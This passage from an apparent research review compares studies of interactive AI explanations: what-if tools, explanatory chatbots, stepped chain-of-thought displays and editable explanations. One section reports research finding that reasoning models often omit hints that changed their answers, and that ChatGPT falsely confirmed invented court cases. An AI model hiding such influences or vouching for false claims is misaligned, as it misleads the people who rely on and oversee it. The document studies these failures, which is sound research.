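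Students with the fixed version could still request new explanations, so it was not completely static. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding sliders, and is weaker evidence about interaction in general. Each group had only about 21 students, and the model may have been too simple for sliders to help much. Only students with sliders could choose which input to rule out, so the two groups' information was not quite equal. That should have helped the slider group, which makes the lack of improvement more surprising.

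Zhou and colleagues had earlier compared interactive and static versions of an online tutorial, with roughly equal content. The tutorial explained Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, an algorithm that uses a student's answers to estimate whether they have mastered a skill. It showed the estimate as liquid in a beaker, filled from vials that stood for probabilities such as the chance of a lucky guess. In the interactive version, people could choose whether an imaginary student answered correctly and watch the liquid move. The static version covered the same ideas in a few sentences.

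Among the 88 people in the analysis, the two versions led to similar test scores. The static version led to higher scores once the analysis took education into account, but some groups in that analysis had only four or five people. In the largest group, 35 people with bachelor's degrees, scores were about the same for both versions.

Neither experiment found a benefit from interaction when the researchers tried to make the interactive and static versions equally informative. This suggests that people did better with Cheng and colleagues' interactive versions because they could find out more, rather than because interacting itself helped. However, both experiments were small enough to miss a modest benefit.

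### Predictions about defendants and professions

Liu and colleagues tested whether interactive explanations improve decisions. In two tasks, people saw seven facts about a US defendant, such as age, race and criminal record. In one, they predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in the other, whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, people read a short biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five.

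The static explanation coloured the facts or words that mattered most to the AI's prediction. The interactive one added a what-if tool, which let people change any of the facts about a defendant with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. They could also see a table of the weight the AI gave each fact or word.

The researchers also tested whether people could catch an AI's mistakes on cases unlike those it had learned from. They trained the AI only on defendants in their mid-twenties or older and on longer biographies. Participants then judged ten cases like these (in-distribution) and ten with younger defendants or shorter biographies (out-of-distribution). In the pretrial task, the AI was right on about 68% of in-distribution cases and 55% of out-of-distribution cases. People without AI help were right on about 61% and 56%, respectively.

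Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups. Some had interactive explanations in a short training phase and while making their predictions. Others had them only in training, had static explanations instead, or had no AI help.

Interactive explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than static ones did on any task, for either kind of case, and they did not reduce overreliance. In the pretrial task, people who had interactive explanations throughout accepted the AI's wrong predictions most often, although the difference from static explanations was not significant. The typical participant took 12 minutes with an interactive explanation and 7 minutes without one.

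People who used AI help came closer to the AI's accuracy on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, and this was generally true whichever explanation they had. Part of the reason was that the AI was less accurate on unfamiliar cases.

People in the two defendant tasks were nevertheless more likely to say that the AI's help was useful when it was interactive. For biographies, there was no significant difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may value interaction more when a task is unfamiliar, since few participants had ever tried to predict whether someone would commit a crime.

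After the defendant tasks, participants named the three facts that had influenced them most. In the pretrial task, people who had used the interactive version were more likely to name age and the type of offence, and less likely to name previous convictions. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to name race and sex, and less likely to name how serious the charge was. Liu and colleagues warn that interactive explanations may reinforce people's biases.

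The warning matters for any tool that a court might use, but the evidence is preliminary. Liu and colleagues judged people's answers by how strongly each fact correlated with what defendants later did, and they acknowledge that race was one of the stronger correlates in the reoffending data. They did not compare the answers with the AI's weights. Someone may have named age because they changed a defendant's age and saw the prediction flip, which would be a correct observation about the AI. The researchers included race and sex to see how people would use them, and say that an AI in real use should leave them out.

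The pilot study suggests another reason why the what-if tool did little for accuracy. Students could use it to confirm that the AI followed a pattern, but not to find out whether there was a good reason for the pattern. One student, for example, asked why the AI treated a violent charge as a sign that a defendant would follow the terms of release. The researchers guess that people are more careful when they face serious consequences. Students tended to reject predictions that went against their intuition, whether or not the AI was right.

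### Telling a bird classifier where to look

People changed the facts of a case in the what-if tool. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) let people change which parts of a photo an AI used to identify a bird.

The AI matched parts of the photo with parts of similar photos it had learned from. People with the static explanation saw five of those photos with the matching parts marked. People with the interactive explanation could also select squares on a 49-square grid laid over the photo for the AI to use, then see its new answer. Everyone had to accept or reject the AI's original answer, which was right about half the time.

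This is close to a control-linked explanation, because the user's edit affects the AI's output. But each edit applied to only one photo, and participants were still judging the AI's original answer.

The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions. They were right 73.57% of the time with the interactive explanation and 72.68% with the static one, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.749). When the AI was wrong, they accepted its answer about 40% of the time with either explanation. The experiment was small, and given the spread of the scores, interaction could plausibly lower accuracy by up to about five percentage points or raise it by up to about six.

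People did use the tool, asking for an average of about two new answers per photo. How well they judged the original answer depended on what happened next:

| Original answer | After the user's selections | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong answer | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong answer | 62.1% |
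| Wrong | Changed to the right answer | 65.4% |

People seem to have taken a stable answer as a sign that the AI was right. This helped when the AI was right, but when it was wrong and kept giving the same answer, they accepted the mistake nearly half the time. Each row used different photos, so some of the pattern may reflect how hard the birds were to identify.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two reasons why the tool didn't help more. Most of the birds were easy to see in the centre of the photo, so the AI was usually using the right part of the image already. Its mistakes also often had causes that participants could not fix by selecting a different part. For example, it compared each photo with only 50 similar ones, and if none of them showed the right species, it could not give the right answer whatever participants selected.

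### What interaction fixed and what overwhelmed people

*Interactivity x Explainability* looked more closely at how people use different interactive features. Each of its 24 participants tried 12 mock-ups of explanations for a bird-recognition model, with about two minutes for each. The mock-ups covered three types of explanation:

- **Heatmaps** coloured the parts of the photo that mattered to the model.
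- **Concept explanations** gave a bar chart of the importance of features such as wings.
- **Prototype explanations** matched parts of the photo with image regions that the model had learned from other photos.

Each type came in a static version and three interactive ones. With filtering, people moved a slider to hide the less important parts of the explanation. With overlays, they pointed at something to see the name or location of a bird part. With counterfactuals, they used menus to edit the bird, for example by changing its wing colour, and saw how the prediction and explanation changed.

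Filtering and overlays mostly solved presentation problems. Twelve people said filtering made the explanations less overlwhelming, because they could control how much they saw. Overlays made it significantly easier to connect the image with the names of bird parts, and people preferred them to the static versions. Designers could probably get some of the same benefit by labelling a static image clearly.

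Twelve people found the counterfactuals overwhelming. Six menus with two options each allowed 64 possible birds, and several parts of the explanation could change at once. In 61 of the 72 trials, people coped by making one edit at a time and undoing it before trying another.

Twenty people also found the counterfactuals useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. Six used them to correct a misunderstanding of the static concept chart, for example by editing a bird part to find out why the chart crossed out some concepts.

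The study cannot establish whether interaction improves decisions, because participants had to say which bird parts the explanation marked as most and least important, not whether the model had identified the bird correctly. Some interactive versions also showed different information from the static ones. For instance, the heatmap filter replaced the range of colours with a mask that either showed or hid each area. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions.

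Based on what people struggled with, it recommends that designers prevent users from making several edits at once, limit the number of options, and start with a static view that is good enough for anyone who doesn't want to interact.

### Why the results differ

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023), a review of 48 user studies, is more favourable to interactive explanations than these experiments are. It reports that interactive explanations seem more useful to people and improve the joint performance of people and AI, but take longer. The results on mental effort and overconfidence were mixed. Kölmel and colleagues point out that much of the research on interactive explanations did not compare them with a static version.

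The results also depend on what researchers measure. People often like interactive explanations, as they did in Liu and colleagues' defendant tasks, even though the explanations may not make them more accurate. Interactive explanations improved understanding in the admissions experiment, which asked questions about the algorithm that people could answer by testing it. They did not improve accuracy in the experiments with defendants, biographies and birds, where people had to judge whether the AI was right.

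A what-if tool shows how the AI would respond to a different case. This helps people predict the AI's outputs (forward simulation), but it helps much less with deciding whether the AI is right about the case at hand. Suppose the loan officer finds that the model would approve her applicant if he owed $9,000 instead of $11,000. She has learned how his debt affects the model's decision, but she still doesn't know whether he will repay the loan.

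People also have to choose tests they can learn from. The officer might discover that the applicant passes if his debts fall to $9,000, or if his income rises from $45,000 to $55,000. Two rules would fit both results. The model may refuse people whose debts exceed a fifth of their income, or it may require either debts of at most $9,000 or an income of at least $55,000. Trying debts of $5,000 won't help her choose between the rules, because he passes under both. Trying debts of $10,000 with an income of $50,000 will, because he passes only under the first.

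She would never run that last test if she changed one thing at a time and then changed it back, as most people did when editing the birds. Single changes are a sensible way to find out what matters, and their results are easy to follow, but they can miss how two inputs work together. A designer who prevents multiple edits to avoid confusing people would also prevent the test that tells the two rules apart.

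*Interactivity x Explainability* warns that users might also keep editing a case until the explanation matches what they already believe. An officer who distrusts young applicants could try different ages until one changes the result, then stop without testing debt.

A program could help by suggesting which changes to try. Liu and colleagues propose generating useful counterfactuals automatically, because people may find it hard to come up with them. Kölmel and colleagues suggest short prompts that explain what a particular change would test. Neither experiment included such help, so its value is unknown. If the suggestions worked, researchers would still need to check whether people learn more by trying the changes themselves than by reading a static list of the same changes and their results.

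## Explanations that users can question or step through

A loan officer using a what-if tool has to ask her question by changing an applicant's details. Language models have made two other kinds of interaction common. She can type a question about an explanation and get an answer in words, or she can step through a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote out before its answer. As with the what-if tool, both change what she sees without changing the model.

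### Discussing an explanation with a chatbot

People have different questions about the same explanation. One person may need to know what the colours mean, while another wants to know whether the method can be wrong. A static display has to cover both in advance, but a chatbot can respond to whichever question comes up.

In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that users could discuss with a chatbot. The 60 participants had no background in explainable AI research. Each saw a picture, the label an image-recognition model had given it, and a feature attribution marking the parts of the picture that influenced the label. A third of them discussed the explanation with a chatbot that the researchers had trained to discuss such explanations. Another third used the same chatbot without the extra training. The remaining third, the control group,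 reviewed the explanation alone for 15 minutes, about as long as the average conversation.

To measure comprehension, the researchers used five pictures that three models had labelled the same way. Participants saw only the models' explanations and had to choose the model that would do best on new pictures. The models' accuracy on a large set of images was 84%, 72% and 57%. If all three recognised a zebra, for example, a model whose explanation marked the stripes and ears would be a better choice than one whose explanation marked the grass, because the second might fail if the zebra were standing on a road. Everyone took the test before and after the session, and guessing would score about 33%.

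| Type of explanation | Trained chatbot | Untrained chatbot | Reviewing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36% → 52% | 36% → 44% | 36% → 32% |
| Grad-CAM | 80% → 92% | 76% → 84% | 80% → 84% |
| Integrated Gradients | 20% → 44% | 24% → 28% | 20% → 24% |
| SHAP | 48% → 80% | 48% → 60% | 44% → 48% |

On average, scores rose by 21 percentage points with the trained chatbot, 8 with the untrained one and 2 in the control group. The groups differed significantly in how much they improved, although each figure in the table comes from only five people.

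More time with a static explanation barely helped the control group. But the chatbots also gave people information that the control group never saw, so a page of written answers might have worked as well as a conversation. The untrained chatbot also let people ask questions but helped much less, probably because its answers were worse. In a sample of answers, annotators judged 72% of its statements correct, compared with 83% for the trained chatbot. Nearly half of the 358 questions people asked were about the explanation they were shown, such as what the colours in SHAP represent, and a clear label could have answered some of those.

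The type of explanation made a bigger difference than the conversation. Before the conversation, people who saw Grad-CAM scored about 79%, while those who saw Integrated Gradients scored about 21%, which is worse than guessing. A designer might therefore gain more by switching to a clearer static explanation than by adding a chatbot to a confusing one.

The test was also easier than real use. Zhang and colleagues chose pictures for which the more accurate models gave more sensible explanations, to test people's understanding rather than the explanations. They acknowledge that feature attributions do not always reflect how a model works. Someone who had learned to look for distinctive features could pass this test and still be unable to predict a model's next label or notice a wrong one.

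### A dashboard and a chatbot for loan decisions

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a Delft University of Technology experiment on conversation with an AI. The researchers asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with the AI's recommendation, which was wrong for three of the ten.

One group saw only the recommendation. A second group had a dashboard with a tab for each of five explanations, including a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a what-if tool. A third group got the same explanations from a chatbot by choosing questions from buttons and menus. A fourth group used the same chatbot, but it also related the explanations to the three facts that had mattered most to the person's first decision. The fifth group could type any question to a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4, which chose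 an explanation and described it in words.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Button chatbot | Button chatbot that discussed the person's reasons | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
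| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

According to the paper's abstract, the conversational assistant led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the statistical tests do not support this. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the button chatbots. On one of three trust scales, people with any of these tools rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. Trust was not significantly higher with the chatbots than with the dashboard.

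People who used the GPT-4 chatbot did worst on the study's objective measure of understanding. The researchers asked each person which three facts most influenced their own decisions, then compared the answers with SHAP's ranking of what mattered to the AI. Someone who understood the AI perfectly but disagreed with it would therefore have scored badly.

The results for overreliance are clearer. With every kind of explanation, people were more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people with the GPT-4 chatbot kept their right answers only 11% of the time, significantly less often than people with the dashboard. He and colleagues added the chatbot group as a follow-up outside their registered plan, so this result needs to be replicated.

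People also spent nearly twice as long with the GPT-4 chatbot as with the dashboard, perhaps partly because the chatbots required them to view at least two explanations for each application. Yet they resisted fewer of the AI's mistakes when using the chatbot. We would expect the opposite if people overlook mistakes because static explanations give them nothing to do.

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group would have done better by accepting all the recommendations, which would have given 70% accuracy. Relying on the AI was therefore reasonable, but the explanations did not help people recognise when they should have ignored it.

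### Four ways to show an arithmetic solution

A reader can check every step of an arithmetic solution, which is rarely possible with a loan recommendation. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used school maths problems to compare plain chain-of-thought text with three interactive versions.

One problem describes a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and asks for the floor area in square feet. The tiles make a floor of 60 by 120 inches, which is 5 by 10 feet, so the answer is 50. Each format presents this reasoning differently:

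- **Plain text** gives the steps as a series of paragraphs, followed by the answer.
- **Interactive text** shows one step at a time, with buttons for moving forwards and back.
- **The program-like version** writes the steps as lines of simple code, such as width = 10 × 6. As the reader runs each line, a panel updates the values.
- **The graph** draws the quantities as boxes joined by arrows. The number of tiles and the size of a tile lead to the width in inches, for example, and buttons take the reader through the steps.

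All three interactive versions also keep the problem and a summary of its numbers in a panel on the left and give each quantity its own colour.

The researchers randomly assigned each of 125 students at two US universities to one format. Each student then reviewed ten solutions. Nine contained a planted error, such as a faulty unit conversion. In the bathroom problem, this could mean dividing 60 inches by 10 instead of 12. Students had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

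| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

A student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90% in the first column, more than any group did. Finding the faulty step is a better test because each solution had four to seven steps, so guessing would usually fail. All three interactive groups did significantly better at this than the plain-text group.

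Students were a few seconds faster with the interactive versions, but no difference between any two formats was statistically significant. The paper prints identical test statistics for the overall differences in accuracy, error finding and time, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes.

Students rated the program-like version most engaging, followed by the interactive text, the graph and the plain text. They judged the solutions most accurately with the graph, so engagement ratings would have been a poor way to choose between the designs. However, accuracy did not differ significantly among the interactive versions.

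The experiment cannot show that interaction caused the improvement, because Zhou and colleagues did not test static versions of the colours, summary, side panel and graph, all of which could appear on a static page. Students did about as well with the program-like version as with the interactive text, even though the program-like version did not limit them to one step at a time. Better layout may have helped by making each step quicker to check, as the coloured path did in the maze experiments.

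Real chains of thought can be much longer than these solutions. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which often checks an answer several times after finding it. On one simple sum about hair clip sales, 65% of the steps were checks and refinements. A second language model divided the text into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and summarised each one. Readers could click on a summary to see the original text.

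Eighteen people tried two layouts of this display and the raw text. They wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the displays, and 17 of them preferred one of the displays to the raw text, which one person compared to "a book without chapters". They were not significantly faster with the displays, and they were no better at judging whether the model's answer was right, with 17 correct judgements out of 18 for the raw text and 17 and 16 for the two displays. The problems were easy, so there was little room for improvement.

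### Feeling that one understands

He and colleagues suggest that their explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand how something works in more detail than they do. A chatbot may strengthen this feeling because it answers every question in confident, well-formed sentences, which give people little reason to notice what the answers leave out.

This would explain why the GPT-4 chatbot led to so much overreliance, but He and colleagues inferred the illusion from people's decisions rather than measuring it. In a direct test, people would rate their understanding, predict the AI's output for several new applicants, and then rate their understanding again. If the first ratings were inflated, the second should be lower, because people would have seen how badly they predicted.

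The image experiment by Zhang and colleagues may show the same problem. People's ratings of their own understanding rose by an average of 0.8 points on a seven-point scale with the untrained chatbot and 1.3 points with the trained one. The untrained chatbot therefore produced about 60% as much improvement in self-rated understanding as the trained one, but only about 40% as much improvement on the test. With 20 people in each group, this is suggestive at best.

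Written reasoning can also persuade people who have grounds for doubt. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew a relevant fact, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. They still agreed with the AI 81.3% of the time when they saw a brief version of its reasoning and 81.7% when they saw a long one, compared with 77.3% when they saw none. Since length made little difference, people may have been responding more to the presence of reasons than to their content, as in the experiments with placebic explanations.

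Asking more questions does not help people catch errors if the answers come from the same unreliable source. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and could be found in legal databases. He would have found the error if he had searched a database himself.

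Sarkar argues that when a language model explains its answer, it produces more text the same way it produced the answer, without access to a record of its calculations. He recommends that chatbots state this when someone asks for an explanation, and then offer arguments for and against the answer. Those arguments could help the loan officer think about an applicant even if they revealed nothing about the model.

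### When the written reasoning leaves something out

A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so it may reveal more than an explanation written afterwards. But it can still be unfaithful, omitting or misstating what led to the answer. This hardly matters for an arithmetic problem, where a reader can check each step, but it matters a great deal for a loan. Suppose the file contains a note that the branch manager favours approval, and the note changes the model's recommendation. If the reasoning mentions only income and debt, the loan officer could step through every line without learning that the note had any effect.

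In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models for this kind of omission by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the overall rate was 53.9%. An earlier study that Young cites found lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

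In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A display that gives access to the original reasoning could therefore reveal influences missing from the final answer, provided that readers open it and any summaries keep the relevant lines.

These percentages depend on how researchers define and detect an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The steps a model writes down may contribute to its answer even if they leave out other influences, but the loan officer would still want to know about the manager's note.

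Readers also misjudge how the written steps depend on one another. For *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed one sentence at a time from chains of thought and recorded whether the model wrote a different sentence later. They showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it. People were right 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Those who spent longer on a question did no better.

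One of the problems asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's reasoning includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing an earlier sentence that gives the same distance made no difference, probably because the distance is also in the question, though a reader would naturally trace the later sentence to the earlier one. Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change how the model started its next step.

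The test identifies what made the model write a particular sentence, but the model might have reached 540 metres either way. A reader who misses the role of "Hmm" can still check the sum. The result is a bigger problem for displays that lead people to read a chain of thought as a record of cause and effect. The arrows in a graph of the bathroom problem show how the numbers depend on each other arithmetically, which may differ from how the model used its own text.

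Written explanations seem to help with predicting a model's behavior on some tasks but not others. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether they help with a test called counterfactual simulatability, using other AI models in place of people. These predictors saw a question and the first model's answer, then predicted its answer to a slightly different question. They were more accurate when they also saw the first model's explanation.

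*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a similar test and found no benefit from the explanations of two ordinary models. It suggests that the results differ because the material did. The positive result came from decisions based on tables of facts, much like a loan application. The negative one came from mistakes and odd behaviour in response to open-ended requests, which are the cases where users have most reason to ask for an explanation.

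A company choosing a model for such a display would struggle to find out how faithful the model's reasoning is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure them differently, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety reports. The company could test a model itself by adding something irrelevant, such as the manager's note, to a set of applications and checking whether the reasoning mentions it whenever the recommendation changes.

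## Explanation and control tested separately

A what-if tool or a chatbot may show a loan officer which debt limit the model uses, but only a control-linked explanation lets her change it. Supporters of this design expect people to read such explanations more carefully, because they have to understand the rule to get the result they want. They also see at once whether they have understood it. For example, if the officer raises the limit from a fifth of income to a quarter, expecting her applicant to pass, and the model still rejects him, she has misunderstood something and has a reason to reread the explanation.

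This argument fits the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues that people weigh the benefit of an explanation against the effort it takes. It also fits the nutrition experiments, where people learned from explanations given as feedback on their answers. But those people found out which meal was right, while the officer only finds out whether she predicted the model's output correctly, and the model may be wrong about who will repay.

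An editable rule gives a user both an explanation and a way to change the system. She might learn just as much from one alone, by reading a rule she cannot edit or by moving an unexplained slider and watching what happens. To find out, researchers would need to compare four groups: people with only an explanation, only control, both, and neither. Most of the studies of control include only one or two of these groups.

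### Correcting an email program through its explanations

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) presented an early system that combined explanation and control. They cite earlier research in which participants said they would pay attention to explanations only if this helped them control the system's predictions. They therefore wanted people to be able to make corrections directly in the explanation, without having to read about a problem in one part of the screen and fix it in another.

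Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program that sorts messages into folders by topic, such as hockey and baseball. People use it in a loop:

1. The program predicts which folder a message belongs in.
2. The user opens the message and sees a cloud of the words behind the prediction. Larger words had more influence, and the colour of a word shows which folder it favours. A bar chart shows how many messages each folder already holds, which also affects the prediction.
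3. The user corrects the explanation, for example by making a word count for more.
4. The program updates its predictions and explanations, and the user can see what changed and undo it.

The program uses a simple classifier called multinomial naive Bayes. For two folders, its calculation amounts to this:

odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (how many times likelier each word is in hockey messages than in baseball messages)

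Suppose the baseball folder holds six times as many messages as the hockey folder, and only one word in a new message helps distinguish the two topics: "Stanley", which is four times as likely to appear in a hockey message as in a baseball message. The odds of hockey are 4 to 6, a 40% chance, so the program chooses baseball. If the user increases the weight of "Stanley" so that the program treats it as nine times as likely in hockey messages, the odds become 9 to 6, a 60% chance. The message moves to the hockey folder, and other messages that mention the Stanley Cup may move too.

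Editing the words a program uses to sort messages can be more efficient than correcting how it sorts individual messages. Kulesza and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, whose colleague Bob writes to her about both hockey and work. If she moves one of his hockey messages to her sports folder, the program has to infer whether she did so because of the topic or the sender. Editing the words lets her specify the reason directly, without waiting for enough similar messages to arrive.

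In one experiment, people who used EluciDebug understood the system 52% better than people who used a traditional version without explanations. They also corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

Both groups could correct the program, so the experiment compared two kinds of control, one with an explanation and one without. No group could read the word cloud without also being able to edit it. People may have understood the system better just because they could see which words it used, and they may have corrected it faster because they could edit words. The results support combining explanation with control, but they do not show that being able to edit an explanation helps people understand the system.

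Kulesza and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people who understood a system better were better at controlling it. This is a correlation, so understanding may have helped people control the system, or controlling it may have helped them understand it.

As with the bank's rule, editing only works if the program uses what the explanation shows. Kulesza and colleagues chose naive Bayes because they could explain it accurately and update it immediately, and they left open whether other models would work. They point out that a designer who explains a neural network as if it were a decision tree is explaining a different model.

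They also warn that people's corrections can make a system worse, which is one reason for the undo function. People may also stop making corrections if the corrections seem to have no effect. In a study of thermostats that learned their owners' habits, people were less inclined to give feedback when the device didn't seem to respond to it.

### Explanations that people cannot act on

In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner and colleagues ran two experiments, one with a weaker model and one with a better one. In each, they separately varied whether people saw explanations and whether people could give the model feedback.

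With the weaker model, people found explanations frustrating if they could not give feedback, perhaps because the explanations showed them mistakes they could not correct. A loan officer who sees that the model relies on an outdated debt figure may be more annoyed than one who sees only a recommendation she disagrees with.

With the better model, the effect of asking for feedback depended on whether people also saw an explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues concluded that designers should not ask for detailed feedback without giving an explanation. For example, they should not ask the officer how much weight debt should have without showing her its current weight.

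These results support combining explanation and control, but they concern people's perceptions. A tool can be less frustrating because people feel heard, even if they don't understand the model any better.

The researchers also tested whether explanations give people the false impression that a model examines its own reasoning and will therefore improve. People expected the model to correct itself whether or not they had seen explanations or given feedback. At the bank, an officer who has overruled 50 refusals of the same kind may assume that the model has learned from her decisions and stop checking for that mistake. If the model does not learn from them, the tool should make this clear.

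### Learning to steer an AI without an explanation

Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Actionable AI*, tested control without explanation. Their 44 participants played a video game in pairs. An AI steered a cart left and right across the screen to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The players had to get the cart to the right side of the screen to pass a blue gate and to the left side to pass a red one.

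One player could not see the gates but could move and resize two circles that influenced the cart. The other could see the gates but had no controls. They had to talk to each other, so the researchers could hear how they thought the game worked. Nobody told them what the circles did or what the AI's goal was. Only half the pairs knew beforehand that there was an AI, and most of those players said afterwards that they had forgotten about it while playing.

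After 30 minutes, including any pauses, 14 of the 22 pairs had done fairly well, passing an average of more than one gate in a row before the pole fell or the cart left the screen. The best pair averaged 11 gates in a row, and the worst passed about a quarter of the gates they encountered.

Some of this success may have come from the AI and the starting position of the circles. The seven weakest pairs all did better on their first attempt, when the circles were in or near their starting positions, than on later ones. One of these pairs passed 12 gates in a row before changing anything, then never passed more than one in a row until their last attempt. Boulard and colleagues do not report how many gates the cart would have passed if nobody had touched the circles, so it is hard to tell how much control helped the successful pairs.

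In the most successful pair, the circles overrode the AI in only about 5% of the cart's movements, compared with about 18% for one of the weakest pairs. Another successful pair overrode it about 15% of the time, though, so there was more than one way to play well.

Boulard and colleagues report that 20 of the 22 people who controlled the circles developed a working understanding of the system. This figure may be too high, because it is also the number who felt they were affecting the cart, and fewer pairs than that played well.

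Many of the players also wrongly thought the circles repelled the cart, and compared them to magnets. The circles attracted the cart, but when it moved towards one, the pole tipped the other way, and the AI quickly drove the cart back under the pole to catch it. The players therefore saw the cart move away from the circle.

Boulard and colleagues argue that this understanding was good enough for the game, and that the true explanation might have confused people. They may be right, but they did not test this, because no group received an explanation. Someone who believed that the circles repelled the cart could predict its usual movements and might do well in a test of forward simulation. But they would be less prepared for the pole to fall when both circles were very large, which happened because the attraction was then too strong for the AI to correct.

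The game also suited trial and error, because players saw the effect of each change within seconds and could start again after a mistake. A loan officer who adjusts a model could quickly learn which setting leads to more approvals, but she may have to wait years to find out whether the extra applicants repay.

### Sliders for editing text

People already have some control over language models because they can type instructions. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) tested whether sliders would be easier. They asked 16 people to revise short texts, such as an urgent message asking colleagues to help fix a crashed system. Everyone used two versions of the tool, one with typed instructions and one with sliders for qualities such as "Urgency" and "Formality".

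The program chose the sliders for each text by having a language model write 30 versions and finding the main ways they differed. A second model named these differences. Moving a slider changed the first model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, rather than its instructions.

| | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, out of 7) | 6 | 2 |
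| Frustration (median, out of 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Average minutes per text | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Self-rated success (median, out of 7) | 6 | 6 |
| People who felt more in control with this version | 7 | 9 |
| People who would prefer it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

The sliders saved people time and effort but did not clearly make them feel more in control. Those who preferred typing liked being able to say exactly what they wanted. Mallavarapu and Gu told participants to rely on the sliders in that version, even though the full tool also accepts typed instructions. Using both might have saved more time and effort and made people feel more in control.

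The sliders also provided a kind of explanation, because their labels and the sample texts for each end of the scale showed people how the model's writing tended to vary. All 16 participants said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in writing. One person wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but did not know how to put this into words until they saw a slider called "Dissonance".

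People may have got this benefit from the labels alone. In a small follow-up, eight other people saw lists of labels but no sliders. In 28 of 96 judgements, they rated one of DimSteer's labels useful even though they had not anticipated it. A designer could therefore try listing these labels next to an ordinary text box.

The study provides little evidence of whether people understood the model. Participants generally agreed that the text changed as they expected (a median of 5 out of 7), but were less sure that each slider changed only what its label described (4.5). Most checked by turning on a view that highlighted the changes. To measure understanding, the researchers could have asked people to predict which of two texts a slider would produce before letting them move it.

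### When people want control more than understanding

People who use everyday apps seem to want control more than explanations. In *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications*, Eiband, Völkel and colleagues (2020) collected 45,448 reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant from 2018. They kept the 9,960 that were clearly negative, used software to group them by topic, and read the most typical reviews in each group to identify users' problems with the apps' algorithms. They then described these problems to 286 survey respondents and asked those who had experienced them what they had done and what would have helped.

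Both the reviewers and the survey participants wanted explanations, but less often than they wanted control. When the survey asked about problems with how Facebook chooses and orders posts in the news feed, participants asked for more control options 43 times and for explanations 18 times. When they described their own attempts to solve these problems, they mentioned controlling the content directly 36 times, for example by unfollowing pages, and looking for an explanation three times.

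People often wanted information about the recommended item rather than the algorithm. Netflix users asked for better descriptions of films so they could choose for themselves. Google Maps users complained that the app switched them to the fastest route after they had chosen a scenic one, and that it ignored the errors they reported. An explanation would have been little use to a driver who already knew what had gone wrong and wanted the app to stop doing it.

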